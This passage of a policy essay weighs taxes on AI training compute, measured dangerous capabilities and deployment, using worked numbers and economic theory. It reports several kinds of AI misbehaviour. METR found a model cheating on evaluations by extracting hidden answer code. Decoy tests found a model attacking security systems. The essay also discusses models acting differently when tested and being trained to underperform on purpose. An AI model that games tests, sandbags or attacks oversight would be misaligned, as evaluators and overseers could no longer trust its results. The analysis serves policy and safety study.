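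Above the exemption, the rate would rise with scale. For example, it could be $0.2 million per 10^24 FLOP up to 10^27, and $0.6 million beyond that. Each rate would apply only to the compute above its cut-off, so the tax owed would not jump when a training run crossed one. A developer would owe $80 million for a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and $780 million for one trained with 2 × 10^27. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the compute for those runs would cost about $350 million and $1.4 billion.

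The rate of a corrective tax should rise with scale only if danger grows faster than compute, so a defender of the rising rate needs a reason to think it does. The best reason is that nobody has experience with models larger than any yet trained. Heim and Koessler single these out as the most important models to cover, because their dangerous capabilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. A company that trains at the same scale a year later, after others have done so safely, probably adds less risk. Lester, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a levy proportional to how far a new model exceeds a threshold tied to the state of the art.

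Any fixed exemption would go out of date, and it isn't obvious which way to move it. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, because a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Evidence that models of a certain size are harmless, or better public defences, would be reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler want regulators to review thresholds at least every couple of months. Legislatures rarely change taxes that often, so an agency or a formula would have to adjust the exemption.

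Finally, the tax would be partly refundable. The developer of the larger model would pay its $780 million and get up to half back once independent inspectors confirmed that the model's weights were secure and its safeguards worked. Faivre and Cen discuss similar reductions for models that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that companies may score well without much reducing the underlying risk.

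With a full refund, compute would determine only the size of a deposit, and the final bill would depend entirely on inspections and tests. But tests miss some dangers, and Heim and Koessler note how difficult it is to prove that a model lacks a capability. Keeping half of the tax non-refundable would charge for dangers the inspectors failed to find.

A government could also add a hard limit to the tax. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a cap on the compute AI companies use for internal research and development, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs. The cap would rule out amounts of compute for which nobody trusted any tax to be high enough.

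### What the evidence would have to show

This version of the tax still depends on several factual claims that research could support or undermine:

- **Does more compute go with more danger above the exemption?** The useful comparison is between large models released at about the same time, using tests of biological and cyber capabilities. If compute predicts little within that group, adjusting the rates will not rescue the tax.
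- **How fast does the compute needed for a given dangerous capability fall?** The government would have to adjust the exemption and rates at least as quickly, or dangerous models would slip below them.
- **Would developers build less dangerous models, or just use fewer counted FLOP?** Their responses to past changes in the price and supply of chips are the nearest available evidence.
- **Would a rate that a legislature might pass change any decision about a frontier model?** If not, the tax would raise revenue without reducing risk.
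- **Can auditors reconstruct a developer's compute when the developer wants the total to look small?** A cloud provider's records help only if the developer rents its chips.
- **Would more expensive compute squeeze safety work?** Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who split their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them beat rivals. A developer in that position might respond to a tax by cutting safety first. Data on how laboratories divide their compute when it becomes scarce would show whether they do.

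## The case against any tax on compute

Economists who oppose compute taxes start from a theorem about how governments should raise money. The theorem is a strong argument against taxing compute for revenue, but a much weaker one against a corrective tax, which charges developers for harm. Other objections do apply to a corrective tax, especially that danger may not grow in proportion to compute.

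### Production efficiency

Diamond and Mirrlees (1971), in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, asked how a government should tax people when it cannot charge each of them a fixed amount regardless of what they do. The taxes it can use, such as taxes on food or wages, change what people buy and how much they work. Diamond and Mirrlees found that the economy should still waste nothing in production, so the government should tax what households buy and sell but not transactions between firms.

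A tax system that leaves the economy producing less than it could is not the best possible one, because the government could improve on it by slightly cutting the price of something that households buy but none sell, such as electricity. Some people would be better off and nobody would be worse off. Demand would change only a little, so the unused capacity could meet it.

A tax on an input creates waste by pushing companies towards more expensive methods. Suppose a company can find a new drug with $60 million of compute or $80 million of laboratory work. A 50 per cent tax on compute raises the cost of the first method to $90 million, so the company chooses the laboratory. Society spends an extra $20 million on the same drug, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the drug itself would raise money without changing how the company finds it.

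The theorem assumes that the government can tax every final good and that firms either make no pure profit or have it fully taxed away. These assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. Jacobs (2015), in *Optimal Inefficient Production*, also finds that the theorem generally fails when individuals have different production technologies. So taxing an input can sometimes be justified, but a supporter of taxing compute for revenue would have to show that compute is one of those cases.

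### How Korinek and Lockwood sort AI taxes

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, apply this reasoning to the main proposals for taxing AI. They treat compute as reproducible capital, which companies can build more of, unlike land. Taxing it therefore discourages investment, whereas a tax on AI services that consumers buy works like a sales tax.

| What the government taxes | What the tax amounts to | When it is mainly useful for revenue |
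|---|---|---|
| Compute | Tax on capital | When AI systems dominate the economy |
| Robots | Tax on capital | When AI systems dominate the economy |
| Tokens, with business use exempt | Tax on consumption | When wages shrink as a tax base |
| Robot services to consumers | Tax on consumption | When wages shrink as a tax base |
| Digital services to consumers | Tax on consumption | When wages shrink as a tax base |

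In the earlier stage, AI replaces much human work, but people still own the capital and consume what it produces. A consumption tax can reach that income without discouraging saving. A tax on capital is only a fallback in case evasion or other practical problems limit the consumption tax.

In the later stage, AI systems control the capital and reinvest most of what they produce, so little of it ever becomes human consumption. The government then has to tax the capital directly. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4 per cent a year. A higher tax would give people more now but slow the growth of the capital that pays for later consumption.

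Even for that stage, they advise exempting AI development from compute taxes. A tax on training compute would fall on that development. It also does not qualify as a consumption tax, because consumers don't buy training runs.

### Spillovers and definitions

Albrecht adds that a compute tax would raise costs for every business that uses AI, from drug companies to weather forecasters. Michel takes up the same argument in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*.

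Albrecht then suggests that the right tax might be negative. A company that trains models or makes chips may teach the rest of the industry how to do it more cheaply. Compute may also resemble steam or electricity, whose suppliers could not capture the value of the inventions that followed. If these benefits to outsiders are large, the government should subsidise compute. But Albrecht says that Nvidia may already capture most of the gains from learning to make better chips, and he doubts that anyone knows how to design the subsidy. He is wary of externality arguments in general, whether they concern AI's benefits or its dangers.

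His practical objection is that no legislature could define taxable compute well. The same graphics chip can train a language model or render a video game. Companies would relabel their work to avoid a narrowly defined tax, while a broad definition would cover everything with a processor. Every exemption would attract lobbyists. Companies could also move their training runs to Canada or the Gulf.

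A tax that starts at 10^26 FLOP would not be too broad. At the speed Heim and Koessler give for an A100 chip, one chip would need about 10,000 years to reach that total, so gamers would not owe the tax. But a high exemption would not stop developers from relabelling their work or moving it abroad.

Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* claims that the costs of reducing AI use would far exceed the benefits. It estimates neither, and the harm it considers is mainly job disruption, so it leaves open whether the benefits of frontier training exceed the expected harm from a catastrophe.

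### Where the two sides part

Diamond and Mirrlees assume that producers do not directly harm consumers. Suppose instead that the drug company's use of compute imposes $30 million of expected harm on other people. The compute method then costs society $90 million, against $80 million for the laboratory. The same $30 million tax that wasted $20 million when compute did no harm now saves $10 million. Diamond worked out the best uniform corrective tax two years after the theorem appeared.

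Korinek and Lockwood also list taxing negative externalities among the lessons of tax theory, and they say that their paper leaves existential risk aside. They describe a case for giving up some production efficiency when redistribution is costly, because taxes on robots, compute or tokens can steer companies towards technology that helps workers rather than replacing them. Their objection is therefore to taxing compute for revenue.

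The theorem still matters when a corrective tax is poorly targeted. In the earlier three-model example, the developer of the benign model owed $150 million more in tax than the harm it caused. That excess is a tax on an input and causes the waste that Diamond and Mirrlees describe.

Albrecht accepts that a corrective tax should equal the damage to outsiders, but he disagrees with the tax's supporters about whether that damage exceeds the benefits to outsiders. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $350 million. Suppose, for illustration, that its benefits to outsiders are worth half as much, or $175 million. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the run causes net harm only if it raises the probability of one by more than about 1 in 57,000. An increase of 1 in 1,000 would mean $10 billion of expected harm, which makes the benefits almost negligible, while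 an increase of 1 in a million would mean $10 million, which would justify a subsidy. The choice between a tax and a subsidy therefore depends on an estimate of the risk, which tax theory does not provide.

The government could treat the benefits and the harm separately by subsidising chip research or the use of AI in medicine while taxing only the largest training runs. This would answer part of Albrecht's objection, though some of the medical benefits may depend on the models those runs produce.

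In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) assume that AI may harm society but still find that corrective taxes do not achieve the ideal outcome, because developers hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. A developer that fears a disaster may hold back without a tax, while one that sees no danger needs a high one, so a single rate is unlikely to suit both. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a period of controlled testing, and then use the test results to decide whether to allow the release.

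### The first developer and the followers

A flat rate per FLOP assumes that each extra FLOP adds about the same harm whoever uses it. Lester disputed this in a comment on a tax proposed by Sammet and Wale, entrants in an AI governance hackathon. Their tax is based on a model's parameter count multiplied by the amount of its training data, with exemptions for small models. Training compute is roughly proportional to the same product, so Lester's objection also applies to a compute tax.

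Lester contrasts AI with carbon. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so it makes sense to charge them all the same rate. But the first company to train a new generation of model advances the frontier, while the next company to train a similar one may add much less risk. Lester calls this an intuition and says he might change his mind.

Suppose five developers each train a model with 10^27 FLOP. The first adds $900 million of expected harm, and the other four add $25 million each. A flat tax set to collect the $1 billion total charges each developer $200 million. If the first developer expects a pre-tax profit of $500 million, it still trains its model, despite the $900 million of expected harm. A later developer that expects a profit of $100 million doesn't train its model, even though the model would have been worth more than the harm it caused.

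A defender of the flat rate can reply that followers may be dangerous too. Every company that holds a powerful model is another target for thieves, and a careless follower might publish weights that the first developer kept secure. Lester's objection is strongest if the main danger is that someone discovers how to build a capability at all, and weaker if each separate copy adds risk.

Another reply is to tie the tax to the state of the art, as Lester suggests, for example by exempting models below 30 per cent of the size of the best existing one. Followers would pay less, but developers would have a reason to wait for someone else to go first. That might slow progress at the frontier, which supporters of the tax would welcome. The tax would also undercharge a reckless follower.

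A rate that rises steeply with scale is another way to charge the leaders more, but Sammet and Wale explain why it could backfire. A $1 trillion tax on a model large enough to be dangerous would stop everyone. If a new method then matched that model with half as many parameters, a proportional tax would fall to $500 billion, which would still stop everyone, but a steeply rising tax might fall to $1 million. The milder rising schedule described earlier has the same weakness. Under it, halving training compute from 2 × 10^27 to 10^27 FLOP would cut a developer's tax from $780 million to $180 million.

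Lester himself thinks a permission system would be more practical than a tax. He guesses that fewer than five firms have a realistic chance of leading at any one time, and an international body could review each firm's plans.

### Prices versus quantities

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman 1974) gives a rule for choosing between a tax and a limit. On a graph with the total amount of frontier training on the horizontal axis, a downward-sloping curve shows what each extra unit of compute is worth to developers. A second curve, which here slopes up, shows the expected harm from each extra unit. The best amount is where the curves cross. If the government knew both curves, it could set a tax at that height or a cap at that amount and get the same result.

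The choice matters when the government is unsure what compute is worth to developers. If it is worth more than expected, a tax lets the amount of training rise, while a cap holds the amount steady and lets the value of an extra unit rise. Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a tax over a cap, in terms of these two curves, is:

advantage of the tax = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here c is the steepness of the developers' curve, b is the steepness of the harm curve, and σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the height of the developers' curve. The tax is better than the cap if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller.

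Suppose one unit is 10^26 FLOP and the best guess is that developers should use 10 units a year, at a tax of $100 million each. Each further unit is worth $10 million less to them than the one before. This value curve is equally likely to be $20 million higher or $20 million lower than expected. Under the tax, developers use 12 units in the first case and 8 in the second, while under the cap they use 10 in both. The table gives the average loss compared with what a government that knew both curves would achieve.

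| Rise in harm with each extra unit | Average loss under the tax | Average loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0.7 million | $16.7 million |
| $50 million | $83.3 million | $3.3 million |

A cap stops some valuable training for little benefit when harm rises slowly, but when harm rises steeply, the two extra units allowed by the tax do great harm. Weitzman compares the steep case to an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply planes is inefficient, but it is safer than naming a price and hoping that enough planes arrive. If AI becomes catastrophic soon after developers pass some level of training, a cap or a licence for each large run is safer than a tax.

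In Weitzman's formula, great uncertainty about the size of the harm does not by itself favour either a tax or a cap. But he shows that a cap does better if the cost of restraint tends to be high when its benefit is high. That seems likely for AI, because a breakthrough could make large models both more profitable and more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would respond to the higher profits by training more, although the greater danger would call for less training.

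### What would weaken the case for a cap

The argument for a cap is weaker if nobody knows where the danger starts. Suppose passing some level of annual training adds $90 billion of expected harm. If regulators know the level is 10^27 FLOP, a cap just below it makes sense. If it could be anywhere between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP with equal probability, each extra 10^26 FLOP in that range has a 1 in 90 chance of crossing it and adds $1 billion of expected harm. The marginal harm curve is then flat across the range, and by Weitzman's rule a tax of $1 billion per 10^26 FLOP does better than a cap. Better evidence about where the danger starts would make the curve steeper and strengthen the case for a cap.

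Weitzman also points out that the difference between prices and quotas lasts only until the government revises them. An agency that could raise the tax within days would have less need for a cap, although a revision after a catastrophe would come too late. He adds that a government is not, in principle, limited to a single price or a single quota. A tax that becomes prohibitive above a certain amount of compute would combine a tax with a cap.

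Prices work better when there are many independent producers, because a single price makes those who value compute least cut back most. Frontier AI has few developers, and their costs probably move together because they depend on similar chips, so a tax gains only a little from this advantage. Christoph's tradable permits would also let compute go to whoever values it most. But *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the trading ratios reflect expected differences in benefits. A careful developer's compute is a poor substitute for a reckless developer's, which favours separate licences.

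Weitzman assumes in his comparison that the government is controlling the right quantity. A cap on FLOP is as vulnerable as a tax to developers who find ways to build equally dangerous models with less compute. A licensing agency could also examine the model and its safeguards, but then compute would no longer determine who may train.

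## The case for taxing measured dangerous capabilities

A tax on measured capabilities would charge a developer for what its finished model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it, so nobody would have to infer danger from FLOP. But the tests would have to be accurate enough to determine a bill of hundreds of millions of dollars, and they would have to stay accurate when developers can save money by scoring low.

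### From test scores to a tax bill

None of the American proposals of 2026 would tax measured dangerous capabilities, so a design has to draw on existing testing practice. In a plausible version, the government would choose and pay an independent tester, which would receive the model as soon as training ends. The developer would also give the tester a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because anyone who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

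The tester examines three areas. In biology, it measures how much the model helps someone trying to make a weapon. In cybersecurity, it checks whether the model can find and exploit software flaws. For autonomy, it measures how long and difficult a task the model can finish on its own, since a model that can work alone for weeks could do more damage if its developer lost control of it. The tester gives the model a level in each area, and a published schedule sets the tax for those levels. If later training or better tools raise a level, the developer pays the difference.

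With invented numbers, the schedule might look like this:

| Level | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | $100m | $50m | $50m |
| High | $800m | $400m | $400m |

Good safeguards reduce expected harm, so they should lower the bill. Suppose the tester multiplies the total by a number between 0.25, for a well-guarded model that only vetted customers can use, and 1, for a model whose weights anyone can download. The three invented models from the earlier example would then owe:

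| Model | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy | Before safeguards | Multiplier | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | High | High | Medium | $1,250m | 0.8 | $1,000m |
| Benign large model | Low | Medium | Low | $50m | 1 | $50m |
| Small biological model | High | Low | Low | $800m | 0.25 | $200m |

Each developer pays a tax equal to its expected harm, whereas the flat compute tax charged the biological developer only $4 million. The frontier developer could save $375 million by improving its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 0.5. If the biological developer published its weights, its bill would rise to $800 million.

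The match is perfect only because the schedule was built to produce it. A real schedule would need a dollar figure for every level, and Faivre and Cen point out that in cybersecurity it is hard to forecast which capabilities people will exploit, or who will exploit them. The levels also create notches, so a developer would owe $700 million more for a model just over the line between medium and high in biology than for one just under it.

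### What the tests can measure now

OpenAI already sorts its models into levels under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that ties capability levels to safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working exploits without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said Astra was the first model it had placed at this level.

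Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate exercises led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

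This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, and training compute alone could not have provided it. But it is less useful for setting a tax rate. A tax based on ExploitBench would be the same for Astra and a successor twice as capable, because both would get a perfect score. The final classification also depended on OpenAI's own judgment of what counts as "many" hardened systems, made when no tax was at stake.

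It also took several weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says only that the company could not rule out the Critical level. A tax law would have to specify what a developer owes while that question is unresolved.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to test in biology than in cybersecurity. A tester can let a model attack a browser on an isolated computer, but cannot let anyone finish making a biological weapon, so the tester has to infer the danger from parts of the task.

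Autonomy scores can depend heavily on how the tester calculates them. The evaluation group METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person a whole day. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

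METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways. The last two columns of the table apply hypothetical tax rates to the results.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | Tax at $10m per hour | Tax at $50m per doubling above one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | $113m | $175m |
| Left out | 71 hours | $710m | $307m |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Over $2,700m | Over $404m |

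If the tax is charged at the hourly rate, the choice of scoring rule changes the bill by a factor of about 24. Charging by doublings reduces that factor to 2.3, but is right only if each doubling adds the same amount of harm. Sampling error also makes the bill uncertain. When METR left out the cheating attempts, its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR's usual rule would also reduce the tax a developer owed each time the tester caught its model cheating, because the measured horizon would fall. Yet a habit of breaking rules makes a capable model more dangerous.

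METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. That is a reasonable way to reach a safety judgment, but a company facing a $710 million tax bill would challenge it in court. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science, and METR's results suggest this was still partly true a year later.

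### Capability and harm

A more capable model can be less dangerous than a weaker one if it behaves better or has stronger safeguards. OpenAI used decoy tests to check whether models given very hard cyber tasks would attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. A tax on cyber capability alone would be higher for Astra, but a tax based on these tests would be higher for GPT-5.6 Sol.

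Refusal rates are just as hard to convert into a discount. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Astra therefore complied about a fifth as often, but a multiplier a fifth as large would overstate how much safer it is against attackers who keep trying. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten attempts would get through at least once with a probability of 59 per cent against Astra and more than 99 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

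OpenAI also runs classifiers that can block requests the model itself accepts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, says the company significantly strengthened its protections because of the Critical finding. A tester would have to assess the whole system and repeat the assessment whenever the company changed it.

### Why developers would look less hard

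The main objection to a capability tax is that developers would gain from not finding capabilities. They could test less, or give the model poor instructions, few tools or too little time during tests. They could also train the model to fail the tax office's particular tests while leaving the ability intact. Under the invented schedule, moving a model from high to medium in biology would save a developer $700 million in tax, enough to pay many specialists to work on lowering the rating. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

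In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem using a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, as when a school pays teachers by test scores and they stop teaching what the test leaves out. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do better with weak rewards or a fixed wage.

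Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, and n people working on a group of hazards avert $50 million × √n of expected harm. If half work on hazards that the tax office tests and half on hazards it doesn't, they avert about $707 million in total. If a capability tax leads the developer to put all 100 on the tested hazards, they avert $500 million. The developer's test results improve and its tax falls, but expected harm is about $207 million higher.

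The result relies on the two kinds of work competing for the same people. Protecting model weights from theft reduces both tested and untested dangers, so rewarding it does not have this drawback. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests generous discounts for broad protections like this and smaller ones for low scores on narrow tests.

A tax could also discourage the openness that current testing relies on. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company. METR found it reassuring about OpenAI's monitoring that the company had caught and reported bad behaviour. If each incident could raise the tax, OpenAI would have a reason to share fewer. Companies already have some reason to hold back, since a Critical finding can delay a release, but a tax would add a direct charge.

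Independent testers would help only if the developer did not control their access. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### A high default charge

The best way to discourage under-testing is for the government to tax every model in the scheme as dangerous by default. A developer could then reduce its tax by proving to an independent tester that its model is less hazardous.

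Environmental economists call this kind of tax presumptive. *Taxing bads by taxing goods* (Eskeland and Devarajan, 1996) proposed taxing fuel or output where measuring each polluter's emissions costs too much, on the presumption that air pollution comes with them. It examined petrol in Mexico City and industrial fuels in Indonesia and Chile. Such a tax reduces the scale of the activity but gives a factory no reason to install a filter. The paper therefore combined the tax with measures that cut emissions per unit of output, and found that the combination could come fairly close to an ideal emissions fee.

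Fullerton and Wolverton (1997), in *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument*, made the second part a refund. The government taxes all production as if it were dirty, then refunds a firm to the extent that it shows it used a cleaner method. In their models this has exactly the same effect as a tax on pollution. With a bottle deposit, for example, everyone pays 10 cents when buying a drink and gets it back by returning the bottle, so only people who throw bottles away bear the charge, and nobody has to catch them littering.

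The refund shifts the burden of proof to the taxpayer. Metcalf and Weisbach's design for an American carbon tax has a similar rule for imports. An importer pays a presumed rate, which could be based on average emissions, unless it proves that a different rate should apply. Sweden likewise applies a high default emission rate to plants that do not measure their nitrogen oxides.

Under a presumptive charge, OpenAI would have owed the full default for Astra on 7 August, when it could not rule out the Critical level, and would still have owed it after 1 September. The charge would also give developers a reason to pay for more precise tests. If it were based on the upper end of METR's interval, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon under the normal scoring rule would count as 40 hours, and OpenAI would owe $400 million at the hourly rate. A test precise enough to confirm 11.3 hours would save OpenAI up to $287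 million.

Unlike a consumer who returns a bottle, though, a developer has no physical proof to offer that its model lacks a capability. *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 2003) also lists relevant caveats, including that differences between firms make uniform rates imperfect and that better monitoring may make a direct tax practical.

### How the default can unravel

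A legislature might refuse to charge everyone the worst-case rate. Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2022), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, show that a government can instead start with an average rate and let each firm choose between a tax on its own proven emissions and a default based on the average emissions of firms that have not proven theirs.

Suppose five developers have models with expected harms of $100 million, $200 million, $300 million, $400 million and $1,000 million. The government knows only the average among untested models, and a test costs $20 million. A developer asks for a test when

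default charge − harm of its own model > cost of the test

The default starts at the overall average of $400 million, and the government recalculates it after each round.

| Round | Default charge | Developers that choose a test | Developers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400m | $100m, $200m, $300m | $400m, $1,000m |
| 2 | $700m | $400m | $1,000m |
| 3 | $1,000m | None | $1,000m |

In the first round, the three safest developers take the test and leave the default because it charges them more than they would otherwise owe. The average for the remaining two then rises to $700 million, which gives the fourth developer a reason to leave. The last developer pays $1,000 million without a test, because everyone can infer how dangerous its model is. If a test cost $350 million, no developer would take it, since even the safest would save only $300 million.

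Cicala and colleagues applied the method to methane leaks from oil and gas wells, which vary enormously. In the version they presented in 2023, they estimated the effects for wells drilled in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico in 2019. A tax on output would cut the wells' lifetime methane emissions by 0.08 million tonnes out of 2.11 million. A tax on each well's own emissions, which full unravelling would reproduce, would cut them by 1.14 million tonnes, or 54 per cent. The slides' headline figure is an 80 per cent cut, but it comes from an approximation that works well only for small taxes.

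The results are weaker when firms can sell elsewhere. For Brazilian steel exported to rich countries, a plain tariff on output achieved 58.9 per cent of the ideal policy's gain, and voluntary certification achieved 58.4 per cent. The dirtiest producers could avoid the tax by selling at home. Charging a fee for certification raised its share to 71.5 per cent, because too many firms otherwise certify, and each one that does raises the default tax on the others. An AI developer that expected to fail its test might similarly serve only countries without the tax.

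### Few developers and unreliable tests

The model assumes very many small, competitive firms, whereas frontier AI has a handful of big ones. This difference matters less than it might seem, because even if the five developers agreed to refuse testing, the safest would lose $280 million by keeping to the agreement and would probably break it. Estimating the average expected harm is a harder problem. Regulators can use surveys of many wells to estimate roughly how much methane a typical well leaks, but they have no such survey for the expected harm from frontier models, and an average for two untested models would be little more than a guess. Starting from a high default avoids the need for an average, though a default set too high would stop useful models whose developers could not prove them safe.

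Unreliable tests are a more serious problem. Cicala and colleagues assume that a firm can make itself look dirtier than it is, but never cleaner. The reverse is mostly true of AI, because a model can easily fail a test it could pass but can rarely pass one beyond its abilities unless it cheats. A dangerous developer can therefore imitate the test results that safe developers would offer as proof.

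Suppose the default tax is $1 billion, a developer whose model passes as safe owes $100 million, and each test costs $20 million. The test misses a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. The developer of such a model gains $70 million on average by taking the test once, because it has a one-in-ten chance of saving $900 million. If it could keep retaking the test, and each attempt were independent, it would need ten attempts on average to pass and would pay about $300 million in tax and test fees for a model with $1 billion of expected harm.

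The tester could allow only one attempt and add a penalty for failing. A penalty above about $78 million would deter the dangerous developer from taking the test, while a safe developer would still take it, even if it wrongly failed 10 per cent of safe models. But if the dangerous developer could raise the miss rate to 50 per cent by training its model to underperform, the penalty would have to exceed $860 million, and safe developers would risk a great deal by taking the test. The presumptive charge solves the problem of developers who don't look for dangerous capabilities, but it does much less about developers who hide them, unless the tester can train the model to try to recover them.

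Someone also has to decide which models face the default. Setting it by training compute, as in the refundable compute tax described earlier, would miss the small biological model. At $2 million per 10^24 FLOP, that model's default would be only $4 million, so its developer would have no reason to ask for a $20 million test. A $1 billion default for every model would catch it, but would also close most university laboratories. A separate default for models trained on biological data would catch the biological model, but not a dangerous small model of a kind nobody had expected.

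### Benchmark exemptions and outright bans

Faivre and Cen discuss benchmark discounts, which are a looser version of the same idea. The discounts could cover fairness and privacy as well as safety, and could go as far as a full exemption. They would make a broad tax on profits more precise, provided regulators chose the benchmarks carefully and kept them up to date.

For catastrophic risk, a presumptive charge is the better design. A fairness score does not measure whether a model can help with a biological weapon, so a company could earn its exemption with a good score without reducing the danger. Developers can also train for public benchmarks more easily than for tests they have not seen.

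Both designs let a company pay and go ahead. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may treat a tax as the price of doing business, and that this is most worrying when the harm is irreversible. Under the invented schedule, a developer could pay $800 million to publish the weights of a model at the high level in biology, and a rich company might accept that. A government that trusted the test enough to charge that much could forbid publication instead. OpenAI's own framework similarly requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model, with no option to pay to avoid them.

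A tax on measured dangerous capabilities is more useful below the level of danger at which a government would impose a ban. Once a model has qualified for a licence, the licence gives its developer no reason to reduce the danger further, but a tax on the remaining danger does. This advantage depends on tests precise enough to distinguish a fairly safe model from a slightly safer one, which is a finer distinction than a ban requires.

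## The case for taxing deployment

A capability test measures what a model could do in the wrong conditions. Supporters of a deployment tax would tax use instead, because a model does no harm until someone runs it. Each new customer might misuse the model, and each new agent (a model that takes actions on a computer, such as running programs or sending messages) might do something nobody wanted.

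A tax on use also continues to affect a developer's incentives after training ends. By then, a flat tax on training compute is a sunk cost and gives the developer no reason to run the model carefully. Extra inference compute can also make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds governments have adopted do not address inference, and proposes monitoring and controls on running models, but not a tax.

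Brian Slesinsky came closer to proposing a tax for this purpose when GPT-4 was new. He suggested a small charge on each call to a language model's API, the interface that other programs use to send it requests. He wanted to discourage people from running models in a loop with nobody watching. A chatbot, by contrast, does nothing between messages, so its user can take as long as they like to think and can always walk away. The blogger thezvi replied in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that the tax would miss the most dangerous uses and mostly discourage harmless ones.

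Besides API calls, a government could tax the tokens a model processes, the number of people who use it, the revenue it earns, or how much it is allowed to do unsupervised.

### Tokens and inference compute

A token tax would charge for the text that goes into and comes out of a model, which providers already count in tokens to bill their customers. The tax would be high for dangerous uses that take many tokens, such as an automated attack on thousands of computers, but very low for those that take few. At a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, a terrorist who used 2 million tokens of help with a biological weapon would pay $2, while a company that summarised 50 billion tokens of customer emails would pay $50,000. Diamond's formula for the best single rate gives the terrorist no weight, because $2 would not change his plans.

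Another problem with Slesinsky's charge per call, as thezvi notes, is that users would try to get more from each call by packing in more work and choosing the most powerful model available. A token tax removes the reward for longer calls but still favours large models. Suppose a task takes 10 million tokens with a 10-billion-parameter model but only 1 million with a 500-billion-parameter model. At $1 per million tokens, the tax is $10 with the small model and $1 with the large one.

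Taxing inference compute reverses this. At two operations per parameter per token, the small model uses 2 × 10^17 FLOP and the large one 10^18. A tax of $5 per 10^18 FLOP would be $1 for the small model and $5 for the large one. Thezvi also thinks any tax on use should be proportional to compute, though he would rather tax training runs. But the tax per FLOP would still be the same whether someone used the model to plan an attack or write a poem.

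### Users and revenue

A tax on users would be based on the number of active accounts. More users mean a greater chance that one of them is malicious, and more people affected if a model goes wrong everywhere at once. But the number of accounts doesn't reflect how well the provider guards the model. Suppose one service has 100 million users, ten of whom try to build a weapon, and its safeguards let one attempt in 1,000 succeed. A second service has 10,000 users, one of whom tries to build a weapon, and its weak safeguards give that person a one-in-ten chance. The small service is ten times as dangerous, with 0.1 expected successes compared with 0.01 for the large one, but at $1 per user it would owe $10,000 and the large one $100 million.

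European law already uses the number of users as a sign of systemic risk. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists criteria the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a model below the compute threshold belongs in the systemic-risk category. One is reach in the European market, which the Commission presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure. The annex also mentions a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission can weigh these criteria against each other, whereas a per-user tax would depend only on the number of users.

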